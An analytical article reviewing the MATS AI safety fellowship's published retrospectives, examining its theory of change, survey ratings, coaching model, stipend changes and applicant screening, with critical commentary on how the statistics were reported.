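# Ryan Kidd's MATS Cohort Retrospectives and Program Evaluations

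## What MATS is and what its reports cover

MATS is a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Established researchers pick the fellows and supervise them on a project for two to three months, mostly in Berkeley, California. The program began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and later became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to co-founder Ryan Kidd's forum profile. Kidd, who has a PhD in physics from the University of Queensland, was co-executive director from 2022 to 2026 and is now chief executive.

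Starting in late 2023, Kidd and his staff published four long reports on how the program had gone and what its participants did next. All four are self-evaluations based mostly on surveys. MATS called participants "scholars" at the time and now calls them "fellows."

### How the program works

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, describes a cohort of 60 scholars supervised by 15 mentors. The next cohort had 63 scholars. Its report, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), by the forum user utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, gives the number of mentors as 20 in the opening paragraph but then lists 23 by name, seven returning and 16 new.

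Mentors bring their own research agendas, and each runs a "stream" of scholars. Neel Nanda's scholars, for example, work on mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering how a trained model computes its outputs. Other streams in these two cohorts covered AI hacking and cooperation between AI systems. Mentors choose their own scholars, and about 15% of applicants got into each cohort. In the summer cohort, 37% of scholars had a bachelor's degree or less, and 23% had a PhD or were working toward one.

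Mentors vary widely in how closely they direct scholars' research. About a quarter of the summer scholars said they had complete creative control over their research direction, another quarter said they were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere in between. In the winter, the median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week.

MATS supplied nearly everything else: housing, an office, money for travel and computing, seminars, and staff who coached scholars on their research and working habits. A community manager dealt with conflicts and mental health. The stipend came from a separate organization, AI Safety Support, which paid $4,800 a month in the winter program.

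Each program had up to three phases.

The Training Phase was a month of remote preparation. In June 2023, 69 trainees took a course called Alignment 201 and read what their mentors assigned. A few mentors also used the month as a further test, so only 60 trainees continued. In the winter, only Nanda kept this phase, and 10 of his 30 trainees continued.

The Research Phase was the main program and lasted eight weeks in the summer and ten in the winter. Halfway through, every scholar had to submit a research plan explaining which risk from AI the project addressed, how the work might reduce that risk, and what the scholar would do. At the end, scholars gave ten-minute talks at a symposium. MATS had the plans and talks graded, so they also served as data.

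The Extension Phase gave selected scholars about four more months, with less supervision, usually to turn a project into a first publication. MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants after the summer program and 36 of 50 after the winter one. It considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the scholar had won outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two grantmakers in the field. MATS treated such a grant as a second opinion on the scholar's research.

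### The theory of change

A theory of change is an account of how an activity is supposed to lead to its intended result. MATS's theory starts from a shortage of supervisors. Few people can teach AI safety research, and supervising a junior colleague takes time away from their own work. Taking someone on also means finding that person money, a desk and somewhere to live. MATS handles all of that, so mentors only have to supervise. In return, mentors get research help and practice at mentoring. The scholars then join existing safety organizations, found new ones, or work independently.

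In a comment on an outside analysis by the research group Arb, written before MATS had published its own alumni figures, Kidd defended MATS's emphasis on speeding up people already heading into the field over converting new ones. He said that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that the work often requires an apprenticeship because much of the knowledge is hard to write down. He added that many rejected applicants are already proficient researchers or engineers without a better option. He thought MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a potential mentor answers their emails.

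In the winter survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of their own projects. But funding, not mentor time, limited the size of these two cohorts, even if supervision is harder to expand in the long run. Rocket and colleagues describe the summer program as funding-constrained, and utilistrutil and colleagues write that in the winter MATS could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Staff therefore allocated places by judging where one more scholar would add most. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced mentor got a first, but the less experienced mentor's first scholar might still add more than the experienced mentor's eighth.

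The choice of mentors also determines which research gets done. MATS describes its mentors as a portfolio of bets, some of which it expects to fail. For each candidate mentor, it considers how much their agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and what they would do without MATS. It has reason to be cautious because, according to the winter report, a cohort of about 60 was entering a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and a program that large can unintentionally shift the whole field toward one style of work.

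What scholars are supposed to gain goes under three headings, and MATS uses the same three when it selects applicants.

- Depth is a thorough grasp of one specialty, plus enough skill in machine learning, computer science or mathematics to do new research in it.
- Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas, a stock of useful results from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature.
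- Taste is judgment about direction: which question to take first, which assumptions to doubt, when to give up on a line of work. The winter version also includes how to measure progress and how to weigh the risk that a safety project makes AI systems more capable.

Another description of MATS's aims has "originality" in place of taste and calls the scheme the "T-model of research."

MATS measured breadth, depth and taste by asking people for ratings from 1 to 10 with fixed reference points. A 10 for breadth meant that the scholar could talk to a researcher at any major alignment organization and seem fluent in its agenda. A 10 for taste meant readiness to lead a research team. The depth scale ran from "complete novice" to "world class". These ratings measure perceived ability rather than the research a person goes on to produce.

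### Why a few scholars count for so much

In both cohort reports, MATS says it believes the expected impact of prospective scholars is "long-tailed." In a long-tailed distribution, such as book sales or personal wealth, a few cases make up most of the total. MATS infers that most of its value will come from a handful of people in each cohort, so it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

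Suppose that in a cohort of 60, three scholars will each contribute 100 units of useful research over their careers and the other 57 will contribute one unit each. The three then account for 84% of the total. If the program fails one of them, and that scholar contributes only one unit, the cohort loses more than a quarter of its value. The cohort's average satisfaction score would barely change, because one scholar's survey answer can shift it by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

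If MATS is right that a few scholars account for most of its impact, average ratings are nearly useless for judging whether it succeeded. Better evidence would be what the strongest alumni did and whether they would have done it anyway. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the summer report, asking which research outputs and scholars the team was most excited about and guessing that one to five scholars might account for most of a cohort's impact. A member of the MATS team found that plausible, and replied that nobody can judge a scholar's trajectory until roughly 3 to 12 months after the program, which was why MATS had left career outcomes for a later report.

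In the same exchange, the team member and the reader disagreed about research done during the program. The team member expected scholars' later careers to have more impact than their MATS projects, and noted that some mentors tell scholars to change direction often, to develop taste, instead of aiming for a finished product. The reader agreed that later careers matter more but thought early output was still a decent predictor of later impact. On this view, the organizers should worry if nobody produces useful original work during a summer. That seems right, though, as the reader noted, a scholar can do well on a project that the mentor had already worked out.

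MATS states the long tail as a belief, and neither report gives data for it. The view is common in discussions of research careers, but it makes MATS's impact harder to judge. In the summer report, MATS attributed most of its expected impact to "developing" the most promising scholars; in the winter report, it changed this to "identifying and developing" them. Identifying people who would have done well regardless is worth much less than improving them, unless it gets them a job or a collaborator sooner. And if three people account for most of a cohort's impact, the difference between a good cohort and a poor one may depend on who happened to apply.

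### The four reports

Two of the reports each cover a whole cohort, from application to closing symposium. The third, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024), is a survey of former scholars. The fourth is MATS's follow-up of the 36 people who stayed for the extension after the winter program.

| Report | Date | People covered | Data collected | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
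| Summer 2023 retrospective | Late 2023 | 60 scholars, 15 mentors | Surveys of scholars before and after, mentor ratings, graded plans and talks, coaching records | Rocket Drew and Juan Gil, primary contributors; Kidd scoped, managed and edited |
| Winter 2023–24 retrospective | May 2024 | 63 scholars, 20 or 23 mentors | Much the same, plus a survey of what mentors gained | Rocket Drew, primary contributor; Kidd managed and edited |
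| Alumni analysis | September 2024 | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni of the first four programs | One survey on jobs, publications and MATS's contribution | utilistrutil, primary author; Kidd scoped, managed and edited |
| Spring 2024 extension retrospective | Follow-up data to December 2024 | 36 scholars | Exit survey (16 replies), follow-up survey and interviews (18 people), staff interviews | Henning Bartsch, primary author; Kidd among five colleagues thanked for help and feedback |

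Kidd managed and edited three of these reports and had a smaller part in the last, so their findings and opinions are the team's. The team also had a stake in the results, and the first three reports each end with a note that MATS is accepting donations.

The alumni analysis stops at the Summer 2023 cohort, so it leaves out the winter scholars. The information MATS published about their later careers is in the extension retrospective and comes from 18 people who had done well enough to get into the extension and chose to reply.

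The team first published the summer report as a "postmortem." Evan Hubinger, one of that cohort's mentors, asked in the comments why they called it that, since the program seemed to have been very successful. A second reader preferred "retrospective," and the team, which had no strong view, changed the title.

MATS does not appear to have published a full retrospective on any main cohort after Winter 2023–24. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) is much less detailed and presents the projects of the 98 scholars in the Summer 2025 cohort. By mid-2026, more than 527 researchers had trained through the program, according to an archived copy of MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. The two detailed retrospectives cover 123 scholars, under a quarter of that total.

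### The program in late 2026

MATS has grown a lot since those reports. Its first full-scale program had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page. For summer 2026 it planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. That is 4.4 fellows per mentor in 2022 and 1.2 in 2026.

The mentor shortage at the center of MATS's theory of change appears to have eased, at least by head count. A team member wrote under the summer 2023 report that MATS had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 115 prospective mentors for a cohort that used 57. But the number of mentors is a poor guide to the hours of mentoring available. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, for instance, now run a joint stream in which several of them may supervise one project, so mentor numbers can rise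 faster than the supply of mentoring.

MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London and finished on December 4, 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page offers successful fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months, compared with about four months for the 2023 scholars. The program now goes well beyond technical research, with seven tracks that include policy and governance, biosecurity, and founding new organizations. The next cohort starts on January 19, 2027. For the one after that, which runs from June 1 to August 20, MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel.

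## How scholars and mentors rated the program

The table gives the main results of MATS's surveys and grading. The summer results come from Rocket and colleagues, and the winter results come from utilistrutil and colleagues. Ratings run from 1 to 10.

| What people rated or counted | Who answered, and when | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending MATS | Scholars, at the end | Mean 8.9, NPS +69 | Mean 9.2, NPS +74 |
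| Likelihood of recommending MATS | Mentors | Not reported | Mean 8.2, NPS +37 |
| Their own mentor | Scholars, at the end | Mean 8.0 | Mean 8.1 |
| Their own depth | Scholars | 7.2 for improvement, at the end only | +1.53 from start to end |
| Their own breadth | Scholars, at start and end | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| Their own taste | Scholars | 6.9 for improvement, at the end only | +1.35 from start to end |
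| Scholars' depth, breadth and taste | Mentors (halfway through, in the winter) | 7.0, 6.7, 7.1 | 7.4, 6.9, 7.2 |
| Support for the scholar's research continuing | Mentors | Mean 8.1 | Mean 8.1 |
| Research plan, out of 100 | Mostly MATS alumni, halfway through | Mean 74 | Median 76 |
| Symposium talk, out of 100 | The audience, at the end | Mean 86 | Mean 86 |
| Professionals they could ask for advice | Scholars, at start and end | Median +4.5 | Median +5 |

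### Recommendation scores

MATS asked scholars how likely they were to recommend the program to a friend or colleague. It reported the mean answer and the net promoter score (NPS), a common measure in customer research. The NPS is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. It ranges from −100 to +100, so the program's scores of +69 and +74 are high. No summer scholar answered below 6.

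Utilistrutil and colleagues call the winter score evidence of "a very successful program." It is good evidence that scholars liked MATS. But they had competed for a place and then received a stipend, housing and introductions to researchers they wanted to meet, so they could have loved the program even if it didn't change what they did next. They also had some reason to be polite, because more than half of each cohort applied to the Extension Phase and MATS decided who got in. At least some of their answers were not anonymous, since one summer scholar confirmed to MATS that an unusually large number was not a typo.

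Winter mentors were less enthusiastic than scholars. One answered 2, which MATS attributed to circumstances unrelated to the program's quality. In a group of about 20, changing that answer to a 7 would raise the NPS by only five points, so that one answer does not explain the gap between mentors and scholars.

Mentors had given up research time, and far fewer of them said MATS had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would. The team blamed the high expectations of first-time mentors and the limits of a ten-week program. Slightly more mentors than expected said they had gained mentoring experience. On average, mentors thought their mentoring ability had improved by 18%, though it is unclear what that percentage means. One mentor planned to take two or three interns the next summer, when without MATS they might have had the confidence for only one or two. These results support MATS's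 promise of mentoring practice better than its promise of research help.

Scholars rated their mentors highly but disagreed about how much of the program's value came from them. In the summer, 61% attributed at least half of it to mentorship, and the individual answers in the report range from 10% to 90%. Many scholars who gave low percentages still praised their mentors but got more from the other scholars and the researchers around Berkeley. In the winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest chose their peers. In the later alumni survey by utilistrutil and colleagues, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. MATS's theory of change starts from a shortage of mentors, but much of what scholars valued came from having about 60 scholars in one place.

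### Research skill

MATS measured skill differently in the two cohorts. In the summer, it asked about breadth at the start and the end, but about depth and taste only at the end. For depth, scholars rated how much their technical skills had improved, where 1 meant no improvement "compared to my counterfactual summer" and 10 meant significant improvement. They had to remember what they could do two months earlier and guess what they would have learned that summer without MATS. Half of the scholars said they might otherwise have done independent research, and 41% said they might have worked at a tech company.

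MATS asked scholars two questions about taste. On average, they rated their improvement in steering their own research 6.9 and in developing a theory of change for it 5.9.

In the winter, scholars rated their current ability at the start and end of the program, and MATS took the difference. These gains can't be compared directly with the summer's 7.2, which is an opinion about how much someone improved. On the winter depth scale, 5 is an average researcher in the field and 10 is world class, so the gain of 1.53 covers almost a third of the distance between them, which would be a lot for ten weeks if the ratings are accurate.

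The winter method is better because scholars don't have to remember how good they used to be, but their idea of the scale can still change as they learn. Two summer scholars rated their breadth a point lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the two had answered inconsistently or had discovered how much they didn't know. Aaron, a commenter who had been through MATS, offered a simpler explanation, that they really did know less. Aaron had concentrated on a few areas during MATS and read less widely.

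The team agreed that forgetting was a good candidate explanation, because scholars had first answered the question right after Alignment 201, a course designed for breadth. Because of that timing, the summer gain of 1.75 also leaves out whatever scholars learned from the course in June. Most winter scholars had no course beforehand and discussed similar material during the program, so their larger gain is weak evidence that the winter program taught more.

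Neither cohort had a comparison group, and most people who do research full time for two months get better at it, with or without MATS. The closest thing to a comparison is an optional survey in which 17 summer scholars judged how useful their time would have been without MATS. Nine said somewhat less useful and eight said much less. Those are guesses from a self-selected quarter of the cohort. MATS had better comparison groups available, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place or the 20 winter trainees who did Neel Nanda's month of preparation but did not continue, but it reported no skill ratings from either.

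Mentors rated the scholars' depth and breadth higher than the scholars did themselves. Halfway through the winter program, mentors gave the average scholar 7.4 for depth, on a scale where 5 is an average researcher in the field. These newcomers may already have been well above average, since MATS is very selective and 28% of them had a PhD or were working toward one. The mentors had also picked these scholars from hundreds of applicants, though, and may not have used the scale as labeled. Rocket and colleagues warn that mentors' standards differ and that not every summer mentor replied.

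The scale's labels also changed. For taste, a scholar who could usually find and pursue good research directions alone was a 7 on the summer scale and an 8 on the winter scale. If winter mentors followed the labels, their average rating of 7.2 indicates slightly worse taste than the summer average of 7.1.

### Predictions, grades and obstacles

Utilistrutil and colleagues also asked mentors what each scholar could likely achieve in the next year "if they wanted to." Of 56 scholars, mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 9 could found a new AI safety research organization.

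The mentors' predictions are the closest either report comes to a forecast, and some of the mentors worked at such labs, so they knew what hiring there involved. But the wording makes the predictions almost impossible to prove wrong, because a scholar who publishes nothing may have wanted to do something else. Mentors also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident. MATS could have solved both problems by asking mentors for the probability that each scholar would have a paper accepted within a year.

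The research plans gave MATS a rough test of what scholars could do. Summer scholars lost the most points when explaining which risk they were addressing and how their work would reduce it, and did better on the practical plan. In the winter, the median scholar got 15 points out of 20 for the risk and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts. Some summer scholars neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want to stay for the extension, and some mentors told them to work on their research instead. The talks scored 86 in both cohorts, but the graders included fellow scholars, who were about to give their own talks or had just given them.

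The Long-Term Future Fund applied a tougher test, since it had to decide whether to pay for scholars' work. It funded 30 of the 42 winter scholars who applied for extension grants. Its decisions were not entirely independent of MATS's coaching, because one of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for the scholars and MATS had designed the research plan around the fund's application.

Scholars also counted the professionals they could ask for advice and the people they could approach about a joint project. In the winter, the median scholar gained five of each. The answers varied widely. One summer scholar reported going from 0 to 999 on both counts, explaining that they now felt able to message anyone. MATS left this person out of its charts. Another reported a drop from 30 professionals to 20.

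The counts include fellow scholars, so a scholar could gain five contacts without meeting anyone outside the cohort. MATS cites remote scholars' fewer new contacts as evidence that its networking events contributed, but only five winter scholars were fully remote.

Finally, scholars listed the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety. In both cohorts, most obstacles were less common by the end of the program. In the winter cohort, the obstacles that declined most were mentorship, collaborators, experience with a specific research agenda, and writing grant proposals. About 70% of each cohort began the program unconfident about writing a proposal, and at least 80% finished it confident. This is the most convincing improvement in either report because the change is large, MATS taught the skill directly, and most winter scholars who applied for a grant then won one.

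Publication record was the most common obstacle at the end of both programs, at 75% in the summer and just over 60% in the winter. It became more common over the summer and less common over the winter. MATS thinks this is because winter scholars focused more on publishable projects. Funding became a more common worry during the winter. Fewer mentors hired their scholars right after the program, and the scholars had just received a grant when they first answered. The team noted that a rise can also be a sign of progress, since people notice new obstacles once they get past earlier ones.

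### Four summaries of the same ratings

In the summer, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors how strongly they supported continuing each scholar's research. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant they were undecided, and a 1 meant they would be fine with it stopping. Together, the report and the comments under it present the answers in four forms.

| Summary | Impression |
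|---|---|
| 94% of scholars got a 7 or higher | Almost everyone succeeded |
| 46% got a 9 or 10 | Nearly half were outstanding |
| The mean was 8.1 | The typical scholar did well |
| The NPS was 38 | Mentors were much less keen on their scholars than scholars were on MATS |

All four summaries use the same ratings: 18% of scholars were rated 10, 28% were rated 9, 48% were rated 7 or 8, and 6% were rated lower. (These percentages give an NPS of 40, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) The summaries differ on the scholars rated 7 or 8, whom the first counts as successes and the NPS treats as neutral.

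The report opened with the 94% figure. A commenter, Vaniver, objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to "94% of scholars succeeded." The team replied by citing the labels on the scale and the shares of 9s and 10s. Another commenter said the labels did not resolve the objection, because people tend to inflate their scores even when 5 is supposed to be the middle. This commenter found the 46% share of 9s and 10s impressive but felt that the report's opening read as an attempt to oversell the program.

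A MATS mentor then said they had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. One skeptic said this changed their mind a bit.

The team asked whether the 46% or the mean would be a better headline figure. The commenter who had complained of overselling preferred plain averages with little interpretation. During the exchange, the team noticed that its chart had cut off the 10s and replaced the chart. It also added the mentors' ratings of depth, breadth, taste and motivation, which it had left out to keep the report short. The 94% stayed in the summary, but the winter report's summary gives the mean instead, along with what a 10 stood for.

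The mentor's comment is a good reason not to read a 7 as a failure. It also suggests that one mentor's 7 could be another's 9, so averages across mentors may be hard to interpret. The NPS is too harsh for this question because it counts a 6 as negative, even though a 6 here leans toward the research continuing. But the 94% is too favorable. The team says in the same report that it expects some scholars will never do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them. If most of the impact comes from a few people, the most useful of these figures is probably the share of 10s, which is about ten scholars.

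The winter mean was also 8.1, but by then a 5 meant that the mentor "moderately" preferred the scholar to continue. The match is less reassuring because the same score stood for a different level of support.

### Ratings of scholars' motivation

MATS also asked mentors how "value aligned" each scholar seemed, meaning how strongly the scholar wanted AI to turn out well. A 10 meant this was the scholar's main motivation by far. A 5 meant it was part of the motivation, but the scholar might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The summer average was 8.9, higher than the average for any research skill.

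The ratings became important in an argument about jobs. Before the winter career fair, 23 scholars said which organizations they wanted to see there, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on the winter report by utilistrutil and colleagues, Akash, who works in AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good elsewhere, such as at a government AI safety institute or a new organization. Kidd answered that most of the cohort worked on topics for which those companies had world-leading teams. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, agreed, and thought the companies were also better places for early-career researchers to learn technical skills. Akash replied that MATS has a lot of influence over the interests of its mentors and scholars because it chooses them.

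Kidd conceded that money or status might partly motivate some scholars, but said their value alignment generally seemed very high. In the winter, mentors had rated the median scholar at 8, and 85% of scholars at 6 or above. He called this "a very encouraging statistic," but worried that well-meaning young researchers might change their values once inside a lab.

The 85% figure has the same weakness as the 94% figure, because the cutoff is only one point above the score for a scholar who might leave the field for convenience. Akash was also mainly asking where scholars would do the most good, which can't be judged from their motives alone.

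Another commenter objected to using mentors as raters, since many of them worked at these labs or closely with them. The commenter argued that if the worry is that scholars want lab jobs for the prestige, it is not very reassuring that people who took that path themselves think the scholars' motives are good.

Kidd responded with a breakdown by type of mentor. Mentors at frontier labs gave their scholars an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78% of them 6 or above. Other mentors gave theirs an average of 8.0 and rated 90% of them 6 or above. Of the scholars who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd concluded that lab mentors were stricter judges or had more scholars with low value alignment, or probably both.

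The commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely and guessed that lab mentors would be somewhat less discerning after correcting for it. They added that MATS was drawing on people who already leaned heavily toward lab careers, especially because funders favored the kind of research labs can do.

Kidd's figures rule out the simplest version of the objection, that lab mentors gave everyone high marks, but they don't show that lab mentors were strict. If the scholars who chose lab mentors cared less about safety, even a lenient lab mentor could have given lower scores than a strict mentor elsewhere. The numbers are also small. If mentors rated about 55 scholars, only about eight scored 5 or lower, and five of those had lab mentors. To tell strictness from a real difference between scholars, MATS would need a lab mentor and a mentor from outside the labs to rate the same scholars.

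## What MATS changed in response

Rocket and colleagues ended the summer report with eight planned changes, and utilistrutil and colleagues ended the winter report with six. The biggest change was in how MATS staff coached scholars.

### Why the coaching was confidential

In the winter of 2022–23, MATS began offering scholars one-to-one coaching from its own staff, under the name Scholar Support. MATS said that one aim was the "air-gapping of evaluation and support," meaning that whoever judged a scholar would not learn what the scholar had told a coach.

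Kidd had argued for this separation in 2022. Evaluators, such as employers, look for flaws, while supporters, such as counselors, help people fix them. Someone with a drug problem will hide it from an employer, and also from a counselor who might tell the employer. An employer could promise not to hold an admission against anyone, but Kidd thought such promises were hard to enforce convincingly. He therefore wanted supporters to guarantee confidentiality.

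Some readers had doubts. One said that people in the effective altruism movement were often very open with employers and funders because they wanted the employers and funders to decide well. Another had stopped being so open because funders never heard enough to judge a personal problem fairly and gave applicants no chance to clear up misunderstandings. A third pointed out that ordinary managers do both jobs.

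MATS scholars had a reason to hide problems from their mentors, whose endorsements affected who got into the Extension Phase. Mentors were also short of time, and some were not the best people to ask about careers or productivity.

In Summer 2023, MATS had five coaches, and 49 of the 60 scholars met with a coach at least once. Ten scholars used half of the 160 hours of coaching. Of the scholars who answered a survey, 55% thought their mentor would not have given them more time if asked, and 35% thought their mentor could have provided little or none of the value they got from coaching.

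Coaches did not normally meet with mentors, so they could lose track of what a mentor wanted as the research changed direction. Two scholars with the same mentor could also have different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot. Rocket and colleagues thought it plausible that strict confidentiality "leaves too much value on the table."

### The switch to Research Management

MATS tried an alternative in the extension that followed the summer program. A staff member in London held a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and asked four questions:

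- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- How much computing are you using, and do you need more?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan?

The staff member then condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Perez said the notes added almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins and wished they had started sooner. MATS made this its main form of coaching for the winter program and called it Research Management.

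One mentor's praise is weak evidence for such a large change, although Rocket and colleagues had already announced that the coaches would start helping mentors manage research. The case for the new system was also partly practical, because optional coaching had gone mostly to the scholars who sought it out, whereas 92% of the winter scholars who answered the final survey had met with a research manager.

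The change gave up part of the separation Kidd had argued for. MATS planned to share information only with the scholar's consent, and one research manager wrote in the comments that scholars used to edit the reports before Perez saw them. Even so, a winter mentor liked having "a check if there's anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me," which a scholar hoping for that mentor's endorsement might fear.

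Some information clearly helped both mentors and scholars. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after a research manager passed on the scholars' feedback. Another said that without a research manager they would have noticed problems much later, or never. One scholar said the main benefit was having someone they could "safely talk with" about dilemmas. MATS did not report asking scholars whether they held anything back from research managers, so it is hard to know how much the change reduced their candor. Scholars could still take personal problems to the community manager.

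A commenter on the summer report had suggested, as a compromise, giving mentors anonymous figures on how common different problems were. That would have protected scholars better, but a mentor could not have learned from the figures which project was stuck.

### What the coaching was worth

In both cohorts, MATS asked scholars how large a grant they would have to receive instead of the coaching meetings to value the two equally. MATS took this question from a 2020 review by the coach Lynette Bye. In the winter, it also asked mentors the question.

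| | Summer scholars (Scholar Support) | Winter scholars (Research Management) | Winter mentors (Research Management) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Likelihood of recommending it, mean | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
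| NPS | +28 | +23 | +7 |

The new service's mean value to scholars was less than half that of the old one, but its median value was a third higher.

The means differ so much partly because one summer scholar answered $40,000, more than three times the stipend for the whole program. The scholar stood by the figure, citing help with choosing a project, career advice and support during difficulties. About 30 people seem to have answered, judging by the total and average for the question about hours. If so, this one answer accounts for more than a third of the total value summer scholars reported. Without it, the mean would drop to about $2,450 but the median would barely move, so the median is a better guide to what a typical scholar thought.

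Even the medians are not directly comparable. The summer figure covers only scholars who chose to attend at least one session, while the winter figure appears to cover everyone who filled out the final survey, including the 8% who never met a research manager.

The best evidence for the change comes from the mentors. The winter scholars' answers add up to $95,810 and the mentors' to $88,000, so almost half of the reported value went to a group that Scholar Support had barely dealt with. utilistrutil and colleagues note that mentors may have named larger sums because they earn more. When asked whether they would have taken the time to provide the same help themselves, 57% of mentors said "probably not."

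All of these sums are hypothetical, since nobody had to give up any money. Winter scholars who reported extra productive hours valued them at an average of $160 an hour, over five times their hourly stipend. They may have included other benefits, such as emotional support, or just been generous. Neither report compares the sums with what the coaches cost, so the reports can't show that the service was worth the money.

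Scholars' likelihood of recommending the service hardly changed. The mean rating stayed at 7.9, and the NPS fell from +28 to +23. The small drop could be due to chance, or to the service now reaching people who would not have sought it out. One experienced researcher who worked alone said they hadn't needed a research manager to stay on track.

Still, MATS expanded the service. Of the mentors who had worked with research managers, 40% thought their manager could use more research experience, so MATS made that experience a key factor in hiring. MATS found that managers helped more in the extension after the winter program than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved. Some junior scholars, though, were unsure what to use their managers for. According to MATS, research managers met weekly with most fellows and mentors by Summer 2025. For Summer 2026, MATS promised every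 fellow a dedicated research manager.

### The stipend

Summer scholars received $40 an hour, according to utilistrutil and colleagues. Afterward, MATS asked alumni the lowest rate they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, including the 35% who would have come for nothing; the rest averaged about $22. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, set the winter rate at $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have been enough for 85% of the alumni.

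The later alumni analysis by utilistrutil and colleagues gives $4,800 a month as the Summer 2023 stipend. This is probably a mistake, since $40 an hour works out to $6,400 a month and $4,800 is the winter rate.

MATS estimates that the stipend cut let it accept about 18 more scholars. At 40 hours a week for ten weeks, it saved $4,000 per scholar, or about $250,000 for the cohort of 63. That would pay for about 16 scholars' stipends at the old rate, or about 18 with the savings on Neel Nanda's trainees included. MATS therefore seems to have counted only stipends. Each additional scholar also needed housing and a desk, so the cut may have made room for fewer than 18.

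Utilistrutil and colleagues admit that the alumni survey was biased. Alumni, unlike applicants, knew how much they had gained from MATS. The survey also missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, a case of survivorship bias. The team replied that both problems would exist at any stipend. That is true, but MATS could have reduced them by also surveying people who turned down a place.

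But 15% of alumni said they would not have come for $30 an hour. If a few people account for most of MATS's impact and also have the best-paid alternatives, losing one of them could reduce that impact by more than several extra scholars would add.

The stipend cut did not visibly weaken the cohort. Applications fell only from 461 to 429, and the share of scholars who had a PhD or were working toward one rose from 23% to 28%. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. This evidence doesn't show whether the strongest candidates stayed away.

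The lower rate lasted for some time. MATS offered $12,000 for ten weeks in Winter 2024–25, or $30 an hour, and $15,000 for 12 weeks in Summer 2026, or about $31 an hour. It now advertises $19,200 for the following summer, which is $40 an hour again, assuming the 40-hour week given in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. After inflation, that is worth less than $40 an hour was in 2023.

### Choosing scholars

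After the summer, the team concluded that a better application process could have identified the scholars who were unlikely to justify the mentoring they received. Applicants already faced demanding tasks. Nanda, for example, asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability.

At Perez's suggestion, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to check winter applicants' general programming ability. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors first had to read the applications and choose whom to test.

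Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors used the scores to choose scholars, so accepted scholars would have scored higher even if the test had nothing to do with research. The gap therefore isn't evidence that the test picks out good researchers. Mentors had also chosen who took the test, and the people they rejected couldn't show what they would have done at MATS.

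A better check would be whether scholars with high scores later did better research than those with low scores. Two mentors had accepted most of the lower scorers, so MATS could have made a rough comparison, but it reported none. This comparison could still understate the test's value, since anyone accepted despite a low score had presumably impressed a mentor in some other way.

One mentor's experience suggests that the scores were useful. This mentor, one of the two who took lower scorers, had turned down one applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later wished their applicants had more programming experience. That is a reason to test for programming when a project needs it, but it provides little evidence about research taste, which MATS also wants.

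MATS then bought enough tests to screen all applicants to mentors who required engineering experience. MATS was still using the test in late 2025, when *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) described an unsuccessful application that took 22 hours. The applicant spent two of those hours on CodeSignal, three on a work test, and most of the rest on questions from individual mentors.

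### Seminars and courses

Attendance at the 23 summer seminars was low, so MATS held 12 in the winter. Scholars rated these 6.8 out of 10 on average.

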